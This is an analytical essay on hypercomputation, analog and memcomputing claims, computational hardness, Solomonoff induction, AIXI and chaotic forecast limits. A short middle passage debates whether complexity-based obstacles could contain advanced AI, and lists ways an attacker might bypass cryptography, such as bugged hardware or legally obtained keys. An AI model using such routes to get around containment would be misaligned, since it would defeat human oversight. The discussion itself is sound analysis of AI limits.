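Deo, Lee and colleagues (2025) moved from simulation to a wind tunnel in *Super-Turing synaptic resistor circuits for intelligent morphing wing*. A circuit of four synstors changed the shape of a wing to reduce its drag-to-lift ratio and recover from stalls. Deo and colleagues report that the circuit learned faster and used less power than a neural network on a computer. They also found that the synstors' conductances drift over time, which would cause errors in a circuit with fixed weights, but a circuit that keeps learning can correct them.

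Both experiments were small. Lee and colleagues project from simulations that a circuit could hold 10^8 synstors if each had a channel 100 nanometres long. At the size they built, that many synstors would cover a square about 14 centimetres on a side, not counting the wiring.

### Soap films and Ising machines

Other machines search for the best answer to a problem by settling into a low-energy state. In a simple example, two glass plates with pegs between them are dipped in soapy water, and a film forms that joins the pegs with nearly straight lines. The shortest network joining the pegs is called a Steiner tree, and finding it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Because soap films tend to shrink, they might be expected to solve the problem in seconds, and Selmer Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor argued on this basis that P equals NP.

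In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson describes testing whether a soap film between glass plates would form the shortest tree connecting a set of copper pegs. With three or four pegs it usually did, but with more it often failed. The same arrangement could give different trees on different attempts, and some films didn't connect all the pegs. Sometimes a film started in a poor shape and took about ten seconds to improve.

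The film gets stuck in a local minimum, where any small change would make it longer even though a very different shape would be shorter. Aaronson compares it to a rock in a mountain crevice that would have to roll uphill before it could reach the valley. Proteins usually fold reliably into a low-energy shape, probably because evolution favoured those that don't get stuck. A protein designed to encode a hard logic puzzle would not have gone through that selection, so it might get stuck.

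An Ising machine is a programmable version of the same idea. It has n "spins", each equal to 1 or −1, and the user chooses numbers h_i and J_ij so that the arrangement with the lowest energy

Σ_i h_i s_i + Σ_(i<j) J_ij s_i s_j

is the answer to the problem. If J_ij is positive, for example, spins i and j have a reason to differ, so the machine could divide people into two teams while separating those who quarrel. Some Ising machines use superconducting loops or lasers, and others are digital chips that imitate the settling process. They add noise or quantum effects to help the spins escape from local minima.

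Kowalsky, Albash and colleagues (2021), in *3-Regular 3-XORSAT Planted Solutions Benchmark of Classical and Quantum Heuristic Optimizers*, tested several of these machines on puzzles with a known answer. Each puzzle is a list of equations about whether three bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. Ordinary algebra solves the equations in polynomial time, but once they are converted into an energy function whose minimum is the solution, almost nothing in the surrounding energy landscape indicates where that minimum is.

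Every solver's running time grew exponentially, roughly as 10^(αn + β) for n spins. The best solver was SATonGPU, a program running on an ordinary graphics processor, with an α of 0.0171. It was at least 100 times faster than the rest, largely because it ran 327,680 attempts in parallel. Fujitsu's specialised digital chip had a similar α but was much slower. D-Wave's quantum annealer had by far the worst growth rate, and its limited wiring meant each variable could require several qubits.

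Those machines date from 2020, but newer tests on the same family of puzzles also show how much such comparisons depend on the baseline. *VeloxQ* (2025), a paper by the developers of the digital solver of that name, reports that Toshiba's simulated bifurcation method, which imitates a network of oscillators, was almost 15 percent from the best energy on large puzzles. Parallel annealing, a more conventional method, found good solutions, and its running time differed from that of VeloxQ's default version only by a constant factor.

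### Memcomputing with waves

The strongest claims for non-quantum hardware come from memcomputing, which uses interacting memory elements to process information as well as store it. Traversa, Ramella and colleagues reported a machine that solves the subset-sum problem "in only one step" (*Memcomputing NP-complete problems in polynomial time using polynomial resources and collective states*, 2014). The problem is to decide whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given target. It is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

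The machine represents each number by the frequency of a wave and combines the waves into a signal that contains a frequency for every possible sum. With the numbers 3, 5 and 9, those frequencies are 0, 3, 5, 8, 9, 12, 14 and 17. The user can find out whether any of the numbers add up to 14 by checking the signal for that frequency. The machine worked for lists of four, five and six numbers, and Markov considers those results credible.

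However, a list of n numbers has 2^n subsets, and the signal has to be divided among them. With 100 numbers, each subset's share of the amplitude is about 8 × 10^-31. Aaronson points out in *Memrefuting* that the frequencies also become too close to separate. If each number has 100 binary digits and the highest frequency is a billion cycles a second, telling neighbouring sums apart would take more than 10^13 years. Spacing the frequencies further apart would require waves far more energetic than any equipment could produce. Markov adds that the original analysis of time and energy left out the step that reads the answer.

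Traversa and colleagues acknowledged that noise prevented their machine from scaling up, but regarded this as a technological limit that another encoding, which they didn't describe, could overcome. Saunders found a similar problem in their more general design, which explores every branch of a search at once but needs an exponential number of memory elements.

The advertised speed-up also relied on a comparison with a slow conventional method. In a *Scientific American* article, some of the same researchers said that a conventional computer would take 10^27 seconds to solve the problem for 100 numbers. Daniele Micciancio replied in a comment on Aaronson's post that a 1981 algorithm needs only about 2^50 steps, which would take less than two weeks at a billion steps a second.

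### Digital memcomputing

*Polynomial-time solution of prime factorization and NP-hard problems with digital memcomputing machines* (Traversa and Di Ventra, 2015) proposes a design that avoids having to read a faint signal. Its elements end up at 0 or 1, so a little noise doesn't matter. The machine is made of logic gates that also work backwards. For example, fixing the output of a multiplication circuit at 15 lets its inputs settle at 3 and 5.

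The paper claims to prove that these circuits come to rest only at solutions, and that the time they need grows at most polynomially. It gives arguments, but not a full proof, that they can't fall into endless cycles. If all this is right, and an ordinary computer can simulate the circuits with polynomial overhead, then P equals NP. Traversa and Di Ventra simulated small examples of factoring and subset-sum on an ordinary computer, but small examples can't show how the time grows in the worst case. Saunders replies that a machine described by such simulations can't be more powerful than a Turing machine, and that the evidence about P and NP is inconclusive.

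Tests on larger problems have given mixed results. In Kowalsky and colleagues' benchmark, a MemComputing employee ran the puzzles on the company's simulated machine, and the solving time grew exponentially with puzzle size, at a rate similar to that of a standard method on one processor core. *Acceleration of digital memcomputing by jumps* (2024) also cites exponential growth on those puzzles, but polynomial growth on another family of logic puzzles, each built around a known solution.

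Di Ventra's own group studied that second family more recently in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra, 2026), using language models to search for better versions of the simulated machine. This table gives the median number of simulation steps for puzzles with N variables.

| N | Tuned baseline | Best version from the main search |
|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 655,000 | 35,000 |
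| 1,810 | 3,097,000 | 125,000 |
| 2,560 | more than 25,000,000 | 655,000 |

The new version needs less than 1/38 as many steps as the baseline at the largest size, and the improvement came entirely from software. Zhang and colleagues fit its step counts with N^1.46, though they note that the curve bends upwards at the largest sizes. Between 1,280 and 1,810 variables, the steps grow about as fast as N^3.7, and between 1,810 and 2,560, about as fast as N^4.8. Exponential growth that doubles the steps every 300 variables or so would fit these three medians well. The medians have wide margins of error, and the team changed a limit on the solver's internal memory for the largest size, so they can't establish that the growth is exponential, but they are poor evidence that it is polynomial.

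### A machine 1,000 times faster

A large constant-factor speedup is still useful, but how much it helps depends on how quickly the work grows with problem size. One way to see this is to compare the largest problem a machine can solve in a fixed time before and after it becomes 1,000 times faster.

| Time for a problem of size n | Largest size before | Largest size after |
|---|---|---|
| 2^n, testing every combination of n yes-or-no choices | 40 | 50 |
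| 10^(0.0171n), SATonGPU's fitted growth on the golf-course puzzles | 500 | about 675 |
| n³, a typical polynomial algorithm | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| n, reading through a list once | 1 million | 1 billion |

The exhaustive search gains only ten choices because 2^10 is 1,024. Even a speedup of 10^20 would add only about 66, which Aaronson calls "peanuts" for logic puzzles with hundreds of thousands of variables. The problem's complexity class stays the same in every row, but the gains in the last two rows could transform an industry.

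Training neural networks is closer to the last two rows than to the first. In September 2025 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that AI training compute was growing roughly fivefold a year. At that rate, a laboratory that increased its compute by a factor of 1,000 overnight would gain about 4.3 years of growth at once.

A thousandfold gain in one component would improve the whole system by much less. If multiplying matrices takes 90 percent of the time in a training run, and a new chip does it 1,000 times faster, the remaining 10 percent still takes as long as before, so the whole run is only about ten times faster.

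## What a stronger solver would add to learning

A learner searches for a rule that fits its data, then uses the rule to predict new cases. Many versions of this search are NP-hard, so a machine that solved NP problems quickly could learn some things that ordinary computers apparently can't. The gain would depend on how often the hard cases come up.

### The dispute over hardness and AI

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, argued that complexity theory makes a sudden explosion of machine intelligence very unlikely. He calculated that if the work of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself (√2 is about 70 percent of 2). He thought the actual difficulty might grow exponentially.

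Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, replies that an AI could at least copy itself, producing a successor 100 percent as intelligent. Naam's model also assumes a fixed amount of computing, though a capable AI might acquire more. But Gwern's main target is the broader argument that most tasks worth doing are NP-hard, so even the best solver can handle only slightly larger problems than its rivals and gains little from being the best.

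People can still find useful answers to an NP-hard problem, because NP-hardness is about exact answers in the worst case. A delivery company, for example, needs a good answer to its own case of the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard and asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Even 60 cities allow about 7 × 10^79 different trips, yet Gwern points out that people have found the exact answer for a case with 85,900 cities. By 2007 they also had a trip through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible.

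Small advantages can also have large effects. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of about 3358, while Magnus Carlsen's highest was about 2882. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94 percent per game. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8 percent of five-game matches. A firm that plans its deliveries 1 or 2 percent better than its competitors might similarly take much of their business, because shipping has thin profit margins.

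In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay on the website of the investment firm Pebblebed, Keith Adams (2026) defends complexity theory as a guide to what AI can do. He argues that nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence", because the word has no technical definition, so debates about superintelligence come down to competing intuitions. Hardness does have a definition, and it is a property of the problem, regardless of who or what is trying to solve it. If no fast algorithm exists for a problem, no mind can discover one. Cryptographers already rely on this when they design ciphers that an attacker can break only by solving a hard problem. Adams suggests that people who want to put obstacles around AI should build them the same way, though he doesn't claim to know how.

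Adams grants that P ≠ NP is unproven. A larger difficulty is that his obstacles would need more than P ≠ NP. A cipher is secure only if nearly every key is hard to find, but even if P ≠ NP, an NP-complete problem may be hard only in rare cases. One of his examples is the knapsack problem, choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a cipher based on a problem of this type, and Adi Shamir broke it four years later because the particular knapsacks it used were easy to solve. Nobody has proved that we don't live in what Russell Impagliazzo calls Heuristica, a possible world where P ≠ NP but hard cases are so difficult to find that cryptography is impossible.

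An attacker may also bypass a hard problem. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency reads encrypted messages without breaking the encryption, such as planting bugs in computers intercepted in the mail or obtaining the keys by legal order. *10 quick takes about AGI* (2023), a forum post on Gwern's side of the dispute, adds that a hardness theorem rules out only a method that solves every case of a problem quickly. In a comment below the post, its author still expects that even a superintelligence will be unable to break some ciphers.

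That concession matters because Gwern's other ways around hardness results don't work against a good cipher. A key that is 99 percent right may be useless, the designer has made typical keys hard to find, and a computer a million times faster can search only for keys about 20 bits longer in the same time. As far as anyone knows, then, Adams is right about problems that somebody has deliberately made hard. For problems that arise in nature or business, a worst-case theorem is weak evidence of difficulty, and one has to look at the actual cases.

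### Protein structure prediction

Naam gave protein folding as one of his examples of exponential difficulty. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein does. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10^47 possible shapes.

Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in 1998 that a simplified version of the protein-folding problem is NP-complete. In their model, each amino acid either repels water or doesn't, and the chain folds along the lines of a cubic grid. The best fold is the one that brings the most water-repelling amino acids next to each other. So unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm finds the best fold for every chain.

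In 2020 DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins in CASP, a contest that checks predictions against laboratory measurements the competitors haven't seen. John Jumper and colleagues reported a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the protein's backbone, which is less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's median error was 2.8 ångströms.

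To predict a protein's shape, AlphaFold uses what it learned from about 170,000 structures measured in laboratories, along with the sequences of related proteins from other species. It doesn't search through all the possible shapes. Two amino acids that touch in the folded shape tend to change together during evolution, because a change in one can make up for a change in the other. The related sequences therefore contain clues about which parts of the chain touch. AlphaFold's accuracy drops substantially when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences.

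This clearly supports Gwern's side. The theorem is true, but it was a poor guide to whether computers could predict the shapes of natural proteins, which evolution had selected for reliable folding. Adams could fairly reply that AlphaFold hasn't solved the NP-hard problem and would probably fail on a chain designed to encode a hard logic puzzle. AlphaFold also predicts the final shape, not the process of folding, so parts of Naam's claim about chemistry may still hold.

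Given a formula for the energy of each shape, a fast solver for NP problems could find the shape with the lowest energy without any relatives to compare. But its prediction would be only as accurate as the formula, and the formulas that computers can evaluate quickly are approximations. Laboratories would still have to measure some structures to check how accurate those approximations were.

### Finding the smallest circuit

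In the general case, the learner has an NP oracle, which answers any question in NP. Given m examples, each pairing some input bits with the correct output, the learner can ask whether any circuit with at most s gates gives the right output on all of them. This question is in NP because anyone can check a proposed circuit by running it on the examples.

The learner repeats the question with different values of s to find the smallest size that works. It can then recover the circuit one bit at a time. It first asks whether some circuit of that size fits the data and has a description starting with 0. If so, it keeps the 0, and if not, the first bit must be 1. It asks one such question for each remaining bit, keeping the bits already found, until it has the whole circuit. Nobody knows a fast way to find such a circuit on an ordinary computer, and Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that a version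 of the task is NP-hard under randomised reductions (translations between problems that may use coin tosses).

A small circuit that fits enough data will usually predict well, for a reason that is easy to prove. Suppose a circuit is wrong on more than a fraction ε of all inputs. The chance that it gets m independent examples right is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are only 2^L circuits with descriptions of L bits, so the chance that any bad one among them fits all the data is less than 2^L e^(−εm). To keep this below δ, the learner needs

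m ≥ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The guarantee requires about 690,000 examples for a circuit of 10,000 bits, an error rate of 1 percent and a one-in-a-million chance of failure. The oracle removes the computation needed to find the circuit but does not change this number. The guarantee also applies only to new inputs that come from the same source as the examples.

Training a neural network by gradual adjustment often works well, but it is not guaranteed to find the shortest rule. The oracle would help most where a short rule exists but gradual improvement does not lead toward it.

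### A secret seed and a fair coin

Encryption software offers an example of such a rule. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short secret number, the seed, into a long stream of bits that looks random. If the program is public and the seed has 256 bits, those bits are the only unknowns. Yet cryptographers believe that for a good generator, no ordinary learner can guess the next bit correctly noticeably more than half the time in any reasonable period. Trying all 2^256 seeds at 10^18 a second would take about 4 × 10^51 years.

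A learner with an NP oracle can find the seed by the same method as before. It asks whether any seed beginning with 0 produces the bits seen so far, which determines the first bit of the seed. It determines the other bits the same way, and after 256 questions it has a complete seed. It can then predict every later bit by running the generator, without the oracle.

Even with the oracle, identifying the right seed requires enough data. If the streams from different seeds look random, each wrong seed has a 2^−k chance of matching the first k bits. Of the 2^256 possible seeds, about 2^56 (7 × 10^16) still fit after 200 bits, and about half of those give 0 as the next bit. The oracle can find a seed that fits, but that seed is almost certainly wrong. After 276 bits, the chance that any wrong seed still fits is about one in a million.

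If the learner didn't know the generator's program, it would have to find that too. If the program were 10,000 bits long, the learner would need somewhat more than 10,256 bits of the stream. It could then search for the shortest program that prints those bits within some time limit.

If the bits instead come from tosses of a fair coin, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the earlier ones were, so any guess has a chance of exactly one half. An NP oracle, a halting oracle or a machine that runs through infinitely many steps wouldn't improve the learner's guesses. With an oracle, though, the learner can tell the coin from the generator. After 1,000 tosses, the chance that any of the 2^256 seeds matches them is at most 2^−744, so the oracle will almost certainly find no matching seed, which shows that the bits didn't come from the generator.

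An ordinary learner fails at both streams and can't tell them apart. It is short of time in one case, and in the other the information doesn't exist yet. (Nobody has proved that good generators exist, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP, since the oracle breaks every one of them.)

### Solomonoff induction

The searches so far had a limit on the size or running time of the rule. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff defined a predictor with no such limit, which considers every program that could have produced the data. Imagine a universal Turing machine whose program consists of coin tosses. Solomonoff's M(x) is the probability that its output begins with the string x:

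M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), added up over the programs p whose output begins with x.

Here |p| is the length of p in bits, so a program that is ten bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much. The predicted probability that the next bit after x is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x). After a thousand 0s, for example, the program "print 0 forever" counts for more than "print a thousand 0s and then 1s", because it is shorter.

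If a program of ℓ bits prints the whole sequence, this predictor makes at most ℓ mistakes. M(x) never falls below 2^(−ℓ), however long x gets, and each mistake at least halves it, because the predictor had assigned the true bit a probability of at most one half. For the 10,000-bit generator with its 256-bit seed, Solomonoff's predictor makes at most about 10,256 mistakes, even if the stream never ends.

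Data with some randomness in them have a similar bound. Let E be the number of errors that somebody who knew the true probabilities would make. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, cite Hutter's theorem that Solomonoff's predictor makes at most

E + O(√E)

errors on average, provided that the true probabilities are computable. With a weighted coin that lands on 1 nine times in ten, an informed predictor makes about 100,000 errors in a million tosses. The square root of that is only 316, so the extra errors number a few hundred times some constant, which is larger if the true probabilities take a long program to compute.

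The predictor can't be computable. If it were, a short program could run it and always print the opposite of its guess. The predictor would then be wrong every time, which contradicts the limit of ℓ mistakes on the output of an ℓ-bit program. Hilary Putnam used this kind of diagonal argument in the 1960s against earlier attempts at a universal method of induction. Sterkenburg (2026) generalises Putnam's argument in *Solomonoff Induction* to show that Solomonoff's approach fails to meet two plausible computability requirements for a universal predictor.

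Sterkenburg also critically examines the claim that the approach justifies Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. One difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. If translating between two languages takes 1,000 bits, a hypothesis may receive up to 2^1000 times as much weight in one as in the other. Enough data will outweigh this difference, but until then the choice of language matters, and no theorem establishes which language is correct.

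### What a halting oracle would compute

Although M(x) is uncomputable, an ordinary computer can approach it from below. It runs every program a little at a time and adds 2^(−|p|) whenever a program p prints x. The total rises towards M(x), but nobody can tell how far below M(x) it still is, because another short program may print x after a trillion more steps.

With a halting oracle, we can compute M(x) to any accuracy. To find out whether M(x) is greater than, say, 0.3, we write a program that adds up the weights and halts if the total passes 0.3, then ask the oracle whether it halts. We repeat this with other numbers to narrow down M(x), and can then calculate the probability of the next bit. The same method works for anything limit computable, since the oracle can determine whether a series of guesses will ever change again.

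Some variants of the predictor are harder to compute. A program may print x and then run forever without printing anything more. Leike and Hutter show that excluding all such programs makes the predictor no longer limit computable, at least for some choices of universal machine. Deciding whether to keep a program requires knowing whether, for every n, it will eventually print n bits, and a halting oracle can't settle such an infinite list of questions.

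### AIXI

In 2000 Marcus Hutter added planning to Solomonoff's predictor, which only makes predictions, to define an ideal agent called AIXI. At each step AIXI chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every environment that a program could simulate, in a broad sense of "simulate", and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will also choose the best action at every later step. With two actions and four possible responses per step, looking ten steps ahead involves about a billion histories.

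Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that no version of AIXI is computable. If one were, an environment could simulate it, giving no reward while its actions match the simulation and full reward forever after they first differ. AIXI would learn to expect no reward from its own policy, but it would also give some fixed positive weight to this environment, where deviating is rewarded. It would then have to prefer an action different from the one it takes, which is a contradiction.

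They regard limit computability as the minimum for an ideal that could guide practical research. AIXI, as Hutter originally defined it for an endless future, does not meet this minimum, for two reasons.

One difficulty is telling whether two actions are tied. Suppose their estimated values are both 0.5000 and still agree after a million more digits. The values may be equal, or they may differ in a later digit, and no finite number of matching digits shows which. Leike and Hutter avoid this problem by accepting any action whose value is within some small ε of the best.

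The other reason is that the original definition counts only the rewards in histories that go on forever. This makes the values harder to compute and gives the agent strange preferences. For example, the original AIXI chooses a reward of 0.01, after which the world continues forever without further reward, over a reward of 1, after which the world ends. Leike and Hutter instead count every reward the agent receives, whether or not the world later ends, and prove that a version of AIXI within ε of optimal is then limit computable.

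| Quantity | With an ordinary program | With a halting oracle |
|---|---|---|
| M(x) | Estimates rise towards the right value | Computable to any accuracy |
| Probability of the next bit, from M | Estimates eventually settle | Computable to any accuracy |
| The same probability, leaving out programs whose output stops | Estimates need not settle, for some universal machines | Not computable for those machines |
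| An action within ε of AIXI's best, counting every reward | Choices eventually settle | Computable |
| An action within ε of AIXI's best, counting only endless histories | Choices need not settle, for some universal machines | Not computable for those machines |

An oracle one Turing jump above the halting oracle solves the halting problem for machines that have a halting oracle. It is enough for every row, and it would also find an exactly optimal action when every reward counts.

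"Computable" here means computable with no limit on running time. A machine with the oracle would still have to evaluate an enormous tree of possible futures, and planning can be hard even in a known environment. But Leike and Hutter show that if AIXI knew the true probabilities of an environment that never ends, an ordinary program could find an action within ε of optimal, provided that the weight given to later rewards is also computable. Most of the uncomputability therefore comes from the agent having to learn which environment it is in.

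An oracle wouldn't ensure that AIXI learns what it needs to, either. If AIXI's starting weights imply that opening a particular door almost certainly leads to disaster, it may never open the door and discover a large reward behind it. Leike and Hutter describe this failure to explore enough. They also construct a different agent, which is limit-computable and sometimes explores to gain information. On average over time, its results approach the best possible in every environment of a very wide class.

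### Could it believe in a halting oracle?

Solomonoff's predictor uses only computable hypotheses. Wei Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, considers what it would do in a world that contains something uncomputable. In Dai's story, aliens offer to sell boxes that answer one halting question an hour. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find no mistakes. People are ready to buy, but the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids it. The AI uses a Solomonoff-type prior, which gives no weight to the existence of a halting oracle, so it attributes the box's success to chance.

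Wei Dai thinks any sensible person would eventually take the aliens' claim seriously, so the prior must be leaving something out. Giving the AI hypotheses that include halting oracles wouldn't fully fix this, because the AI would then rule out boxes that solve the halting problem for machines with those oracles. He had earlier proposed weighting hypotheses by the length of their descriptions in set theory, but that prior gives no weight to a device that decides the truth of every statement in set theory.

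Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, replied in a mailing-list discussion, *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (Wei Dai, 2009), that Solomonoff induction is only meant to predict as well as any computable reasoner could, and doesn't assume that the universe is computable. Suppose a scientist believes in the box, and a program of ℓ bits could reproduce all her predictions. That program is then one of the hypotheses in the mixture, with a weight of about 2^(−ℓ). If we score each prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, Solomonoff induction's total can never fall more than about ℓ bits behind hers. This holds for any data, including the answers of a real oracle.

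If the aliens supplied a second box and its answers matched the first box's a thousand times, Solomonoff's predictor would assign a high probability to another match, because "copy the first box" is a short program. This would hold even for halting questions that no one on Earth could answer.

Wei Dai accepted much of this but found cases where the bound isn't enough. Suppose a being with a hypercomputer works out each of the predictor's guesses and makes the next bit the opposite. The predictor is wrong every time, while somebody who always guesses 0 is right infinitely often. Yudkowsky answered that the predictor's probabilities would move towards 50 percent, so its logarithmic score would still be only finitely worse. He also objected to judging a method by its performance against a strictly more powerful opponent.

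Wei Dai looked for a case without an opponent and used the busy beaver function. BB(n) is roughly the longest time a program of size n can run before halting, and it grows faster than any computable function. Imagine a sequence of runs of 1s, with lengths BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on, each followed by a single 0. A bet on 0 pays 1 if the next bit is 0, and a bet on 1 pays 2^(−100) whatever the next bit is. A person who knows how the sequence works should soon bet on 1 every time, because the runs are so long that these tiny payments add up to far more than 1.

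An agent that bets according to Solomonoff's probabilities does slightly worse than the person. After a run of length N, it gives the next run a fair chance of ending at some easily described length, such as 2N or N². Whenever this probability exceeds 2^(−100), the agent bets on 0 and almost always loses a payment. Over infinitely many runs, its losses exceed the person's without limit.

These losses are a tiny part of the total. Fewer than about 2^100 lengths can have a probability that high, so the agent gives up at most about one unit per run, out of winnings that soon become extremely large. Wei Dai anticipated this reply and suggested replacing the busy beaver numbers with an uncomputable sequence that grows slowly. His examples still depend on a world that keeps producing the values of an uncomputable function, and on bets whose payoffs magnify very small errors in probability. But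 they show that a guarantee about logarithmic scores doesn't automatically extend to decisions.

*Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (Wei Dai, 2012) gives another version of the objection that applies to every possible prior. For any probability distribution P over the whole numbers, let x be the smallest number whose probability under P is below some extremely small limit. That sentence is a short description of x, so a prior that favoured everything with a short description ought to give x a higher probability than P does. One commenter replied that the sentence doesn't count as a description for Solomonoff's purposes, because no program can use it to compute x. Wei Dai answered that we can't be sure physics will never allow a device that finds x and shows it to us.

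Yudkowsky's bound seems to me the better answer for a learner that runs on an ordinary computer, since nothing else it could run would predict much better in the long run. Wei Dai's objection is stronger for a learner with a halting oracle. Such a learner could run Solomonoff's predictor, but a rival with the same oracle could use hypotheses that the predictor leaves out, and on some sequences the rival's lead would grow without limit.

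## Predicting chaotic systems

The present state of a chaotic system may completely determine its future, but forecasts still fail because they depend on more digits of that state than anyone has measured. This differs from the next toss of a fair coin, which no learner can predict because the result doesn't exist yet.

A simple rule shows how this happens. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, and drop the whole-number part. In binary, this moves every digit one place to the left, so 0.1011 becomes 0.011, then 0.11, then 0.1. Suppose someone has measured the starting number to 30 binary digits, or about nine decimal places, and wants to predict whether the number will be above or below one half after each step. This depends on the first digit, so she can predict it correctly for 29 steps. Step 30 depends on digit 31 of the starting number, which she never measured. The digits of almost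 every number look like coin tosses, so from then on she can only guess. Although the rule takes one line of code, even a halting oracle couldn't help her find digit 31.

### The forecast horizon

In a chaotic system, a small error grows by a roughly constant factor in each unit of time. An error that starts at δ is about δe^(λt) after a time t, where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the growth rate. A forecast is useful until its error reaches some tolerance Δ. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the horizon:

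T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

The error doubles every (ln 2)/λ units of time, so the horizon is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between δ and Δ. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1975) reported that the large global weather models of his day generally gave a doubling time of two to four days. With a two-day doubling time, a temperature error of 0.1 degrees grows to about 3 degrees in five doublings, or ten days. Measurements 1,000 times more accurate allow about ten more doublings (2^10 is 1,024), which adds about 20 days to the horizon. Adding another 20 days would require measurements a million times more accurate than the original ones. Each equal extension of the horizon requires dividing the initial error by the same factor again, as Budanur and Kantz (2022) point out in *Scale-dependent Error Growth in Navier–Stokes Simulations*.

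Computers add rounding error, but this usually matters much less. Standard double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits. A rounding error in the last digit needs some 53 doublings to become as large as the quantity itself, which takes 106 days if errors double every two days. A measurement error of one part in 1,000 needs only ten doublings, or 20 days. A machine with perfect arithmetic would remove the rounding error and leave the measurement error, so its forecasts would fail at nearly the same time. (Precise measurement is costly here for the same reason as in an analog computer that has to read the deep digits of a weight.)

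### Small eddies and the finite horizon

Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that within a finite time, two nearly identical states of some fluids become as different as two states picked at random, and that this time "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". If so, better measurements can extend a forecast of such a fluid only up to a fixed limit, whereas the formula sets no limit.

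The formula assumes a constant growth rate, but small eddies change faster than large ones. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, explain that an eddy of size ℓ in turbulent air turns over in a time proportional to ℓ^(2/3), and that an error takes about that long to spread to the next larger size. Suppose the largest eddies turn over in one day and each size is half as wide as the one before. An error that starts in infinitely small eddies then reaches the largest after

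1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + ... ≈ 2.7 days.

Instruments that perfectly measured the ten largest sizes of eddy, down to those about 1/500 as wide as the largest, would give a prediction horizon of 2.68 days. Perfectly measuring all the smaller eddies too would add less than 40 minutes.

The same conclusion follows if the growth rate depends on the size of the error. In turbulence, an error of size δ has a growth rate of about c/δ², where c is a constant, so an error one tenth as large has a growth rate 100 times as high. The time it takes to grow from δ to Δ is then (Δ² − δ²)/2c. As δ shrinks to zero, this time approaches Δ²/2c, whereas the earlier formula would approach infinity. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* proposes this kind of error growth as a mechanism for a finite horizon in weather forecasts.

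In real air, viscosity smooths out eddies below a certain size, about half a millimetre near the ground. For errors too small to disturb the smallest remaining eddies, the original formula applies again, and better measurements extend the horizon. But those eddies turn over so quickly that the gain is negligible. For a wind of ten metres per second and eddies a kilometre wide, Valadão and colleagues' estimate implies that extending the forecast by one turnover of the largest eddies would require dividing the initial error by a number with more than 13,000 digits.

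The random motion of molecules sets a limit long before that. In *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024) ran many copies of a simplified turbulence model from the same starting state, with different thermal noise in each. For values typical of the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere, their fitted formula implies that the noise makes eddies ten centimetres wide unpredictable after about two seconds, and eddies a kilometre wide after about 17 minutes. These times hardly depend on how strong the noise is. But the model uses a single number to represent all the eddies of a given size, and Bandak and colleagues say it is an open question whether real fluids behave the same way.

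These times don't directly give a limit for weather prediction. A large weather system is thousands of kilometres wide but only about ten kilometres deep, so its flow is nearly two-dimensional. In the usual theory of such flow, small eddies take about as long to turn over as large ones, so the sum becomes 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which grows without limit. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* says the main objection to Lorenz's 1969 model is that it used equations for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for an energy distribution inconsistent with them. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues also note a tension between Lorenz's finite barrier to prediction and known theorems about two-dimensional fluids.

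*Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* reports neither a proof nor a disproof of a finite prediction horizon for the full equations with viscosity. The proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026 is about whether a smooth flow can break down. The existence of such a flow wouldn't by itself show that small errors in the atmosphere must reach the largest weather systems within a fixed time.

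### Hindcasts of 30 days

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the idea of a two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 study by Jule Charney and colleagues, in which a model's errors doubled every five days. It also cites more recent estimates from detailed physics models, in which runs that start from almost identical states stop diverging after about 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

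Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts the weather six hours ahead, then feeds each prediction back in to forecast further ahead. It usually starts from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model. Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast from an ERA5 state, compared its forecast with the weather that followed, and calculated how to change the starting state to reduce the error. They repeated this up to 100 times for a two-day forecast, then repeatedly lengthened the forecast by three days, adjusting the starting state again each time. These were hindcasts, since they already knew the later weather.

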